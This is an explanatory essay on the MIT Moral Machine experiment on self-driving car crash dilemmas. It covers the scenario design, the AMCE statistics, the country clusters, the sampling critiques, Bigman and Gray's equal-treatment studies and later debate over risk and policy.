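# The MIT Moral Machine Experiment and Its Critics

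## How the Moral Machine asked its questions and measured the answers

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab opened it in June 2016, and it reached a much wider audience than they had planned for. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), published in *Nature*, analysed about 40 million of the answers, from 233 countries and territories. Critics have since attacked the paper's statistics, its sample, its questions and the idea that public preferences should guide machines at all. Many of these disputes depend on how the website constructed its crash scenarios and what the published numbers measure.

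### From the trolley problem to a website

The crash scenarios are based on the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments in moral philosophy. In the original case, which Philippa Foot described in 1967, the driver of a runaway tram will kill five people on the track ahead unless he steers onto another track, where he will kill one. Most people think he may steer. Judith Jarvis Thomson later added variants, including one in which a bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people think that is wrong, although the number of deaths is the same. Philosophers use this contrast to work out which principle separates the two cases. Asking the public about such cases to learn what a car should do is a different use. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) describes trolley-style problems for autonomous vehicles as perhaps "the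 most prevalent (mis-)use of a philosophical thought experiment" in artificial intelligence.

The project grew out of a smaller study, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which reported six online surveys of US residents and appeared in *Science* in June 2016. In one survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, approval fell to 23%. Participants were much less keen to own such a car. When they imagined a family member in the car with them, their median likelihood of buying one that minimised casualties was 19 on a scale from 1 to 100, against 50 for one that protected its passengers. They were also less likely to buy a car if the government regulated it, with a median likelihood of 21, against 59 for an unregulated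 car. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a law requiring casualty-minimising cars might lead to more deaths overall by delaying a safer technology.

Those surveys mostly varied how many people were at risk and who was in the car. The paper closes with questions the surveys could not answer, such as whether cars should take age into account and what to do about cultures that judge these trade-offs differently. Awad and Dsouza recall in *Inside the Moral Machine* that the three authors worked out a follow-up in a bakery near MIT, about six months before the *Science* paper appeared. Awad and Dsouza then built it as a companion survey, modelled on personality quizzes and designed to encourage sharing. It went online on 23 June 2016, the day the paper was published, and crashed half an hour later.

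In the 2018 paper, Awad and colleagues write that any attempt to devise ethics for artificial intelligence must at least take notice of public morality, because citizens who reject the rules can refuse the cars. They offer the three strongest preferences as possible "building blocks" for machine ethics, or at least as topics that policymakers should consider. Awad and Dsouza put the aim more modestly, saying that they wanted to start a conversation and were not proposing to train real cars on the data or to replace moral philosophy. These aims are compatible, but using the preferences as building blocks requires numbers that mean what policymakers take them to mean, whereas a rough measurement is enough to start a conversation.

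### One session

The 2018 paper draws on the site's "Judge" mode, which presented scenarios in sessions of 13. Other modes let visitors design scenarios, browse them, or try three classic trolley cases. Each scenario showed one crash with two possible outcomes, each killing one group and sparing the other. The question "What should the self-driving car do?" appeared above the pictures, and the visitor had to pick an outcome. Survey researchers call this a forced choice, since visitors could not answer "treat both alike".

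The groups came from a set of twenty characters: a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man, an elderly woman, a large man, a large woman, a male and a female athlete, a male and a female executive, a male and a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each group had one to five members. One scenario in every session combined characters at random. The other twelve tested six attributes, with two scenarios for each. Awad and colleagues give the rules for building these twelve scenarios in the paper's supplement.

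| Attribute | How the website built the two groups | Possible line-ups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Species | Pets against the same number of humans | 193,038 |
| Social status | Characters of lower perceived status against the same number of higher status | 58,547 |
| Gender | Female characters against their male counterparts | 791 |
| Age | Younger characters against older ones of the same gender | 461 |
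| Fitness | Less fit characters against fitter ones of the same gender | 461 |
| Number | A group against the same group plus one to four extra characters | 1,168,629 |

"Young against old" scenarios could pair a child with an adult, an adult with an elderly person, or a child with an elderly person. Because the website drew each pair separately, an ordinary adult man could appear on both sides of the same scenario. In the number scenarios, the larger group always included a copy of every character in the smaller one, so visitors never had to weigh one doctor against two criminals. The extra character could be a cat. For status, the site used a wide range of characters, but the main analysis compared only homeless people with executives. "The Moral Machine Experiment" adds that "social value" refers to common perception and that the paper does not endorse valuing some humans above others.

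Three more attributes varied alongside these six. The website chose at random which group would die if the car stayed on course and which if it swerved (two versions). It chose whether both groups were pedestrians or one group or the other was inside the car (three versions). It also either left out the crossing signals or showed a given group crossing legally or illegally (three versions). Multiplying the 1,421,927 line-ups by these 18 combinations gives 25,594,686 scenarios, rounded to "26 million" in the 2018 paper.

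Every scenario began with a sudden brake failure, and every death was certain. Passengers died when the car hit a concrete barrier. The car never mistook a child for an adult. Awad and colleagues concede that these assumptions are technologically unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project tractable. Visitors saw only pictures unless they clicked a button for a description. After the thirteenth scenario, the site showed visitors which character they had spared most and how they compared with everyone else, and invited them to share the result. From October 2016, it also offered an optional survey on age, gender, income, education, politics and religion.

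### From clicks to an effect

One of the paper's examples shows why a single answer is hard to interpret. The car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. A visitor who chooses to keep the car on course might be favouring the young, punishing jaywalkers, protecting passengers or refusing to intervene, and the recorded answer is the same in each case.

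Conjoint analysis is a survey method for separating such motives. The researcher randomly varies several attributes at once and estimates from many choices how much each one matters. The Moral Machine team adopted the version that Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) presented to political scientists in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. Its central quantity is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. In the Moral Machine, this is the difference in the probability of being spared between two values of an attribute, averaged over everything else that varies. The AMCE is still one of the most common targets of conjoint studies, according to *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026).

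To write this as a formula, let Y be 1 if the visitor spares a group and 0 if not. Let T be the attribute of interest, with values t₁ (say, young) and t₀ (old), and let x stand for all the other features of the scenario, which occur with probability p(x). Then

$$\text{AMCE} = \sum_x \big( E[Y \mid T=t_1, x] - E[Y \mid T=t_0, x] \big)\, p(x)$$

The bracket compares young and old groups in otherwise identical circumstances, and the sum averages that comparison over the circumstances used on the website. Nobody chose the website's mix of barriers and signals to resemble real crashes.

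The paper reports an AMCE of 0.49 for age, which means visitors spared the younger group in about 74.5% of choices. The AMCE here is the share of scenarios in which visitors spared the young minus the share in which they spared the old, not a percentage of people. A younger group always faced an older one, and whenever one was spared the other died, so if visitors spared the young in a share p of the scenarios, they spared the old in 1 − p. The AMCE is therefore p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and setting 2p − 1 = 0.49 gives p = 0.745. The AMCE of 0.06 for staying on course likewise corresponds to a split of 53 to 47.

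The calculation rests on three main assumptions, and Awad and colleagues tested what they could. One is that earlier scenarios do not affect later answers. To test this, they estimated the nine effects separately for each of a session's thirteen scenarios and found only small differences. Another is that position on the screen does not matter. The site shuffled left and right, and again the estimates barely changed.

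The remaining assumption, random assignment, is less well met. *ConjointNet* (2025), which reuses the data to test a model for predicting choices, points out that the Moral Machine did not follow the fully randomized design that conjoint analysis requires. For example, passengers can never be jaywalkers. Pooling all passengers and all pedestrians would have confused the effect of sitting in the car with the effect of having no traffic signal to obey. The analysts therefore compared passengers with pedestrians only where there were no signals, and legal with illegal crossing only where both groups were on foot. They also reweighted the data because the site showed scenarios without signals more often than the others. This seems a sound correction for the combinations the site showed, but it cannot show how people would judge the ones it left out.

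In another check, which is harder to interpret, the effects were larger among visitors who had opened the text description. The researchers infer that the published effects may be too small, since some people failed to recognise the characters. That could be right, but visitors chose whether to click, and people who read descriptions may simply answer more consistently.

### Two limits of the measure

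A standard conjoint experiment pairs profiles at random, so respondents sometimes choose between two young candidates. The Moral Machine's main analysis includes only scenarios that set opposite groups against each other. Awad and colleagues explain in the supplement that the site had recently added a small proportion of scenarios comparing the same group, such as men against men, and that they excluded these from the main results. They write that including them with equal weight would have halved the effects of species, status, gender, age and fitness.

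This happens because when both groups are the same age, one lives and the other dies, so that age group survives half the time whatever the visitor thinks. If those scenarios were mixed equally with the originals, the survival rate of the young would drop from 74.5% to 62.25%, and that of the old would rise from 25.5% to 37.75%. The gap would shrink from 0.49 to 0.245 even though no visitor had changed their mind. The effects of swerving, of being a passenger and of crossing legally would go up, presumably because visitors rely more on those features when the characters don't differ. The effect of number would stay the same, since the site added no scenarios with equal groups for that attribute.

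So number, which ranks second in the published results, would overtake species, which ranks first. The authors think including the extra scenarios would have made the comparison between the nine attributes unfair, which is a reasonable ground for leaving them out. But it also means that "age matters more than the law", as a claim about sizes of effect, depends partly on which pairs the website showed. The direction of each effect is much more reliable than its rank.

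The other limit would remain under any choice of pairs. An AMCE averages over people, so it mixes how many of them lean one way with how strongly they lean. Suppose that 40% of visitors always spare the young, while the other 60% slightly favour the old but decide mostly on other grounds, and spare the young 45% of the time. Overall, visitors spare the young in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 67% of choices. This gives an AMCE of 0.34 in favour of the young, even though most visitors lean towards the old.

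Political scientists have argued over how much this matters. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, object that researchers often read AMCEs as majority preferences, when an AMCE can point in the opposite direction even if every respondent is rational. Defenders of the measure accept the mathematics but deny that it is a flaw. They reply that in an election the AMCE gives an attribute's average effect on a candidate's vote share, which is what most students of elections want to know, and that this figure should reflect how strongly voters feel. In their example, nearly all right-handed voters might prefer a right-handed candidate, other things being equal, yet hardly anyone would vote on that basis. Counting the voters who hold this preference would make handedness look very important, while its AMCE would be close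 to zero.

The defence is convincing for elections but less so for the Moral Machine, which has no vote share to predict. The 2018 paper's case for consulting the public is that citizens who disagree with a car's rules may refuse to buy it or tolerate it on the road. That depends largely on how many people disagree, and the published effects limit that number only loosely. With opposites always paired and every visitor counted equally, the only guarantee is that the share of people who lean towards the favoured side is larger than the AMCE. That means more than 49% of visitors for age and more than 6% for staying on course. The true shares are probably a good deal higher, but a visitor who finished one session answered only two scenarios built to test age, which is too few to tell a firm conviction from a slight leaning.

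## What the answers showed and whose answers they were

The 2018 results cover 39.61 million decisions that about 2.3 million visitors made up to 20 December 2017. From the largest effect to the smallest, visitors preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, people crossing legally over jaywalkers, higher status over lower, the fit over the less fit, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers. They also slightly preferred the car to stay on course. Awad and colleagues single out the first three preferences as strong. The order of these three means little, since it partly reflects which pairs the website showed, but the gap between the effect sizes for age (0.49) and staying on course (0.06) is probably too wide to result from the design.

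The one fully random scenario in each session made it possible to compare single characters. Visitors spared a lone girl 15 percentage points more often than a lone adult, and a lone cat 16 points less often. They spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most often, and spared criminals less often than dogs.

The team used the optional survey, which 492,921 people completed, to check whether these preferences depended on who was answering. A regression on the six traits it recorded found effects that were "all below 0.1". Awad and colleagues write that men were 0.06% less inclined to spare women, and that people one standard deviation more religious were 0.09% more inclined to spare humans. The percent signs are probably a mistake. The regression predicts a yes-or-no choice, so a coefficient of 0.06 would mean six percentage points, which is not trivial for a gender preference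 that ranks seventh out of nine.

The team compared contrasting groups of respondents on each of six traits, such as the most religious quarter with the least religious, and people earning under $10,000 with people earning over $80,000. In every comparison, both groups leaned the same way on all nine attributes.

### Three clusters of countries

The team inferred each visitor's country from the IP address. For each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, they calculated the nine effects and converted them to z-scores, which show how many standard deviations a country lies above or below the average country. They then used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each country in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time until only one is left. They chose Ward's method, which at each step merges the pair that adds least to the spread within clusters. The mergers form a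 tree, and cutting it near the top gives three branches, which Awad and colleagues named Western, Eastern and Southern.

The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster is mostly Latin American but also includes France and some places with French ties. The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and stronger preferences for sparing women and the fit. Answers hardly differed between clusters on whether to spare pedestrians or passengers, or people crossing legally or illegally.

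These are differences of degree, which can be easy to miss on a relative scale. The project's results portal scores countries from 0, for the weakest preference among 117 countries, to 1, for the strongest. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists four countries' scores. On sparing more lives, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. On sparing the young, Mexico scores 0.68, the United States 0.63, Japan 0.28 and China 0.10. Japan's zero means that its preference for sparing more lives was the weakest of the 117, but it was still a preference. Even the lowest national effects for number were around 0.4, so visitors in those countries spared the larger group in about 70% of choices.

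Awad and colleagues then compared the national effects with other facts about the countries. The coefficients below are rank correlations, where 1 means that two measures put the countries in the same order.

| Measure of the country | What it goes with in the Moral Machine | Correlation | Countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individualism | Sparing more lives | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
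| Rule of law | Sparing people who cross legally | 0.30 | 122 |
| GDP per person | Sparing people who cross legally | 0.34 | 110 |
| Income inequality | Sparing people of higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |
| Cultural distance from the United States | Distance from the United States in Moral Machine effects | 0.49 | 72 |

"The Moral Machine Experiment" offers explanations for most of these. For example, collectivist cultures stress respect for older members of the community, and people in countries with weak institutions see more rule-breaking and may tolerate it more. The individualism scores come from the psychologist Geert Hofstede and rest largely on surveys of IBM employees, so they also have a sampling problem.

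The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing more lives also rose and fell together across countries, with a correlation of 0.65. The two preferences probably share some cultural source. Careless clicking could also produce the correlation, because random answers pull every effect towards zero, but it should then have weakened the preference for humans over pets too. That preference barely correlated with the one for the young (0.004) or the one for more lives (0.11).

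None of these relationships is strong. A one-standard-deviation rise in the rule of law goes with an increase of only 3.4 percentage points in sparing people who cross legally. In a regression on 65 countries, cultural and geographic distance from the United States together explain about 18% of the variation in how much countries' Moral Machine effects differ from the American ones.

### How well the clusters hold up

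Awad and colleagues tested the clusters against the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which uses surveys of values to sort countries into nine groups, such as Protestant Europe and Latin America. They cut their tree into nine clusters and calculated two scores. The first, purity, labels each cluster with its most common cultural group and measures the share of countries that fit their cluster's label. It was 0.59. The second score is stricter because it allows each cultural group to match only one cluster, and it was 0.54. Both were well above the scores of 1,000 random groupings.

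Comparing the clusters with random groupings is a weak test, because any geographical signal would beat random groupings. About four in ten countries were in a cluster dominated by a cultural group other than their own. The cluster with the United States and Canada also contained Vietnam, Tunisia and Qatar, and a mostly Latin American cluster included Turkey and Azerbaijan. The test also provides little evidence about the three large clusters, because the team ran it on nine clusters.

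The team's other checks tested whether the clusters were compact and well separated, without reference to any map. One was the silhouette index, which compares a country's distance from the rest of its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. On this index, a different merging rule, average linkage, beat Ward's method whenever there were fewer than ten clusters, including when there were three. On a second index, Ward's method beat average linkage but did worse than another algorithm, k-means. The team chose Ward's method for its overall record. That choice is defensible, but it means "three moral clusters" is one reasonable summary of the data among several.

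Two features of the method add to this doubt. Z-scores give all nine attributes equal weight, so the preference for staying on course, which ranged only from about 0 to 0.09 across countries, influenced the clusters as much as the preference for humans over pets, which ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. The smallest national samples are also noisy. A country with 100 respondents who each finish one session supplies about 200 choices on age. If the true effect is 0.49, the 95% margin of error is about 0.12 either way, which covers most of the range between countries. Some small countries may therefore be in their cluster by chance. In a check on language, the clusters were nearly the same when the team used only answers from people who had not opened the text descriptions.

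### Evidence from classic trolley cases

Two later studies bear on how far moral judgements differ between countries, though neither used the crash scenarios. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed 70,000 people's answers to the classic trolley cases on the same website. Switch is close to Foot's tram case, and Footbridge is Thomson's case of the large man. Loop is like Switch, but the other track leads back to the five, so they survive only if the one person's body stops the vehicle. Averaged over countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in all 42 countries.

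Willingness to accept a sacrifice varied much more than the order did, including within Asia. The United States was among the most willing Western countries, while China and Japan were among the least willing Eastern ones, so studies that compare only these countries may exaggerate the gap between East and West. Willingness also correlated, at 0.56 to 0.67, with how easily people in a country can form new relationships, and Asian countries accounted for most of that pattern. These differences within Asia are a reason not to treat the Eastern cluster as having a single moral outlook.

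The sample was skewed in the same way as the main experiment's. Of the roughly 20,000 people who filled in its survey, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, recruited separately, through 140 laboratories in 45 countries. About 65% of their 27,502 participants were women, so any findings the two studies share are unlikely to result from an excess of men. But most participants were again young and educated.

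Bago and colleagues sorted their countries into the Moral Machine's three clusters and asked participants to rate, from 1 to 9, how acceptable it was to sacrifice one person to save others. In every cluster, people found the sacrifice less acceptable when the rescuer had to use physical force on the victim. On the trolley version, force lowered ratings by 0.85 points in the Eastern cluster, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western. The researchers found very strong evidence in the Western cluster that force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others, but the evidence in the other two clusters was inconclusive.

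The samples were too uneven to show that this was a cultural difference. The researchers planned for 1,800 people per cluster, but the main trolley analysis had 2,971 in the Western cluster, 690 in the Southern and 323 in the Eastern. The exclusion rules had removed 80.6% of all participants, most often for already knowing this kind of dilemma. When the researchers kept those people in, they found strong evidence in the Southern cluster as well, and when they excluded nobody, they also found it in the Eastern cluster. Both results appeared only for the trolley version. The planned tests for a link with collectivism were inconclusive.

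Together the two studies make it more believable that people in very different countries lean the same way but differ in how strongly. Neither study tests the division of countries into three groups, which Bago and colleagues adopted, or the preferences about age and status.

### Who answered

In a letter to *Nature*, Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) argued that the experiment is "no basis for policymaking". The sample is one reason to agree. Visitors chose to come to a website about self-driving cars, often because somebody had shared it. Of those who described themselves, about 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The large sample does not make the visitors more representative. The age effect has a standard error of 0.0008, but that figure covers only chance variation among the kind of people who visit the site, not how their answers differ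 from other people's.

How much this matters depends on the effect. Suppose that people like the visitors make up 10% of a population. For the whole population to be evenly split on age, the other 90% would have to spare the young in only 47% of choices, 27 points less often than the visitors did. That is hard to believe, because no group in the survey favoured sparing the old. Visitors split only 53 to 47 in favour of staying on course, so a gap of about three points would be enough for an even split, and gaps of that size are common.

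Awad and colleagues have three replies. The most direct is post-stratification, which means reweighting the American sample to match census data. They divided US survey takers by age, gender, income and education into 300 cells and compared them with 15 million census records. If a cell held 10% of the population but 1% of the survey takers, each answer in it would count ten times. The 20 cells with no survey takers covered less than 4% of the population. After reweighting, only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much.

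This is good evidence that the surplus of young men does not drive the American results. But reweighting cannot correct for whatever made people visit the site. A retired woman who plays a game about driverless cars may not think like other retired women, and reweighting makes her answers count for more. The authors acknowledge this and note that the analysis would need to be repeated for the other 129 countries.

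Their second reply is that the national results fit known cultural and economic measures, which they call "good signals about the reliability of our data". The fit shows that the answers are more than noise. But if the visitors were unusually young and technically minded everywhere, the effects could be wrong by a similar amount in every country and the correlations would be just as strong. Selection might even create a correlation. The authors suggest that wealthier people are overrepresented, particularly in unequal countries, which could partly explain why visitors from those countries favoured higher-status characters.

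The remaining reply is that the sample resembles the "internet-connected, tech-savvy population" most likely to buy driverless cars first. That may be true, although the researchers admit that they cannot easily verify it. The reply also fits poorly with their own case for consulting the public, which depends on the wider population tolerating these cars on its roads, including pedestrians who never buy one. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports a 29-country survey in which 57% of adults would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car.

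### How much each country should count

Even with a perfect sample from every country, researchers would still have to decide how to combine the results. The worldwide averages count each decision equally, so countries where many people took part, such as the United States, Russia and Germany, dominate. Giving every country the same weight would make Luxembourg count as much as India. Weighting by population would give China and India the most influence, and China's preference for sparing the young is among the weakest. Awad and colleagues describe all three options as justifiable and open to criticism.

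Researchers who reuse the data have to choose how to weight respondents, whether or not they discuss that choice. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each country as a single voter. Since the largest national sample had 448,125 people and the smallest had 101, a respondent in the smallest sample would count more than 4,400 times as much as one in the largest. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far language models' choices lie from the 2018 worldwide averages. A model can therefore score well by matching the choices of a mostly young, male and educated group from the countries with the most visitors to the site.

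Weighting by country also treats each nation as if it had one view. Bautista and colleagues found that differences between countries explained only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes to driverless cars, robotic surgery and job losses from AI. Those questions were not about crashes, but if the figures for crash dilemmas are similar, national averages are a poor guide to what an individual citizen thinks.

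### Representative samples

As of late 2026, no one seems to have repeated the full nine-attribute design on representative samples. The nearest equivalent is a Swedish study, *Should it stay, or swerve?*, in which Habla, Kataria and colleagues put dilemmas about self-driving cars to a representative sample of 1,317 people, who made 12,815 decisions. *Life and death decisions* (2020) used 993 Americans from an online panel for one of its studies. Some recent studies are much smaller, such as *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, which estimates the weight of six moral considerations, including physical harm and legality, from 89 participants.

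Testing nine attributes on a representative sample is feasible in one country. An AMCE is an average, so nobody has to see all 26 million scenarios. A random sample of 1,000 people, each answering one session of 13 scenarios, would measure the age effect to within about 0.04. Awad and colleagues reasonably argued in 2018 that doing this in hundreds of countries would "verge on impossible".

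## How the answers change when the question changes

Even a representative sample would have had only two answers to choose from on the website. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this forced choice explains why the public seemed to want cars to treat people unequally. Someone who thinks a car should ignore gender cannot express that view when the only options are killing a man or killing a woman.

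### A third answer

Bigman and Gray, both psychologists, ran three studies. For the first, they recruited about 3,000 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched them roughly to the US and British populations on age, gender and ethnicity. After attention checks, 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons remained. Bigman and Gray replaced the Moral Machine's crash pictures with eight general questions, one for each attribute except species. About half of the participants, selected at random, had to choose between two answers, such as programming cars to kill elderly people and save children, or the reverse. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

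When participants had only two answers to choose from, they reproduced the Moral Machine's pattern, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. When a third answer let them treat both groups equally, 97.9% chose it for men and women. Equal treatment was also the most common answer for every other attribute except the number of lives.

The two figures for gender can be reconciled. When a question is about gender alone, people have nothing else to decide on, so even a slight preference settles the answer. That would explain why the 87.7% is far more lopsided than the website's result, where gender was one of the weaker preferences. Nearly everyone seems to drop the preference when the question allows it.

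The third answer was the only one that did not mention killing, which gave it an unfair advantage. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the personal features of the people at risk, such as age or gender. Most participants still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

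In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars they would allow on the road. One used only structural features, which describe the situation, such as how many people are at risk and whether the car must swerve. The other also used personal features, such as age and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because participants had to accept or reject the personal features together. Neither car matched the views of someone who wanted to protect children but opposed ranking people by status.

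Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the website had made visitors choose between Black and white people. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not mean the public wanted racist cars. They think the same is true of gender, age and status.

### The reply, and the trouble with age

In a reply that *Nature* printed with the critique, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) accept that visitors could not state a preference for equality, but argue that they could still have acted on one. Every scenario varied at least two attributes, so people who thought cars should ignore age could have based their choices on something else, such as whether the car had to swerve. If millions had done so, the age effect would have disappeared.

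The preference for sparing the young does not show that the website's visitors wanted cars to use age. In Bigman and Gray's first study, about 80% of participants chose equal treatment for children and the elderly. If 80% of the website's visitors had ignored age, they would have spared the young half the time and added nothing to the AMCE. Even if everyone else had always spared the young, the AMCE could not have exceeded 0.2, and the published figure is 0.49. So unless the website's visitors were far less egalitarian than Bigman and Gray's participants, many people who would choose equal treatment must save the child when they have to pick. A person can consistently object to a rule about age and still choose the child when the only choice is between a child and an old man.

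Awad and colleagues have a stronger argument about the wording. They point out that one could equally describe the third answer as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray's second study used a wording between the two, and the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but by only about five on gender. The wording seems to matter most where people are already divided.

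The reply also contains new data. After finishing their 13 scenarios, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a visitor who wanted the car to treat them alike could leave it in the middle. In all, 585,531 people moved at least one slider. They still strongly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. The most common setting was neutral for fitness, gender, swerving and the choice between pedestrians and passengers, all of which had shown weak effects in the original results. The two methods gave clearly different results only for status. Visitors had spared higher-status characters in the scenarios but now mostly set the slider to equal treatment. The researchers suggest that the scenarios had picked up a bias that visitors would not want cars to act on.

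However, the website started each slider at a rough estimate of the visitor's own preference, based on the answers they had just given, rather than in the middle. For age, the estimate usually relied on two scenarios designed to test it, plus any relevant choices in the others. People tend to stay near a number they are shown, so a visitor who had twice reluctantly saved a child would have found the slider already set towards the young. Awad and colleagues also looked separately at the people who had moved each slider and found much the same pattern. That helps, but someone who moves a slider part of the way can still be influenced by where it started. The best evidence in favour of the sliders is the result for status, which shows that visitors could overrule the estimate when they disagreed with it, although most did not do so on age.

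A later study suggests one reason why age is so hard to settle. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) point out that a car needs a more specific rule than "treat them equally", because it will still hit someone. They asked 102 people about a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Instead of choosing which person to save, participants could choose a rule that ignored who the people were: pick at random, alternate between the two kinds of victim, or take no action. They chose the impartial rule 90% of the time for gender and 74% for status, but only 41% for age, where they chose to save the child in the other 59%. Taking no action was the most popular rule, at 76%, compared with 67% for random choice and 61% for alternation.

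Support for treating people equally regardless of gender barely depends on the question. It was 97.9% and 92.6% in Bigman and Gray's two studies and 90% in the later one. Support for equal treatment on age fell from 77.3% to 61.1% to 41% as the third answer became more explicit about what the car would do. The later study is small, with a margin of error of up to ten points, and it warns against comparing the age figures directly. Still, Bigman and Gray's claim that people "overwhelmingly" want equal treatment looks right for gender and fitness, probably right for status, and too strong for age.

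Bigman and Gray's first study and the 2025 one both drew their participants from Prolific, whose samples may not reflect the public's views. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, a Sentience Institute report, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) gave the same survey about AI to 1,510 Americans from Prolific and to 1,099 from panels that matched the census more closely. The two samples differed on 82% of the items, although the researchers had paid for Prolific's "representative" option. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the other sample. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI did not reliably explain the gaps. The survey did not cover self-driving cars, but if answers about crashes were off by a similar nine points, the result for gender would still clearly hold, while the 41% for age could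 be a tie. Bigman and Gray recruited participants for their other two studies through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and did not try to match the population.

### A rule for every car

Jaques, in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, thinks adding a third answer would not fix the underlying problem. The Moral Machine has people choose what one car should do in one crash, as if a good answer for a single driver could become the rule for all cars. But Jaques writes that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy", and argues that a policy has effects no single case reveals.

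Jaques argues that a rule sparing children over the old is unacceptable as a policy, even if each swerve seems justified, because it would shut the old out of public places. In a supermarket car park, for example, children could run about in safety while cars swerved away from them and into elderly shoppers. Other rules fail in the same way. If cars always mounted the pavement to avoid people in the road, everybody would be safer walking in the road. If they spared people crossing legally at the expense of jaywalkers, they would in effect impose the death penalty for a minor offence. Thinking about policies also brings up options that the website left out, such as guardrails, better-placed crossings and clearer sightlines. For the crashes that remain, Jaques leans towards leaving the outcome to chance.

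Bigman and Gray's studies give this argument less support than one might expect. They asked how cars should be programmed, which is already a question about policy. Participants moved away from the Moral Machine's pattern only when they were offered a third answer, so thinking about a general rule was not enough to change their minds. Even with the third answer available, 53.1% in the second study supported the rule that Jaques compares to a death penalty, and most answers in the 2025 study favoured saving the child. However, none of these participants heard about the car park. They may have approved of a rule without thinking about how people would have to live with it, which is what Jaques worries about. A proper test would describe those consequences first.

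The car park scenario is exaggerated. The rule would apply only when a car could not avoid hitting someone, and a car at walking pace can nearly always brake in time. A danger that small would hardly keep old people indoors. A complaint about fairness remains, because every old person would carry a little extra risk on every trip for someone else's benefit, without having agreed to it.

Thoma, in an essay for the London School of Economics, also objects to treating a designer's choice as if it were a driver's, but her argument is about risk. She imagines a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Going to the second would save more lives on average (1.5), yet Thoma sees nothing wrong with a coordinator who prefers to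 be sure of saving someone.

Suppose that a designer must fix the same choice for a hundred independent cases like this. Always taking the safe option saves 100 people. Always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. Caution was reasonable in a single case, but here it saves about fifty fewer people on average. Thoma argues that we must choose between cars that copy good human judgement case by case, which may do worse overall, and cars built to do best overall, which will sometimes choose in ways that a decent driver would not. She does not conclude that the designer's view must prevail.

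### Putting the probabilities back

Thoma's two perspectives diverge only when outcomes are uncertain, and the Moral Machine's scenarios contained no uncertainty. Real cars work with estimates. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), errors in perceiving and classifying objects are still the main way self-driving cars fail on the road. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) urged researchers to study how cars should manage risk, and warned that the trolley problem could draw attention away from the rest of the field. Schuessler devoted an article to the subject, *The probability problems of the Moral Machine Experiment* (2024), in the journal *AI and Ethics*.

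The experiment left out probabilities, so its results don't settle cases where the risks differ. Suppose a car can take a path with a 10% chance of killing a child or one with a 30% chance of killing an elderly man. The 2018 paper shows that most visitors would spare the child if both deaths were certain. A programmer needs to know how much extra risk to the man people would accept to protect the child. The AMCE of 0.49 doesn't answer that, because it describes how often visitors chose the young rather than how many times more a young life should count.

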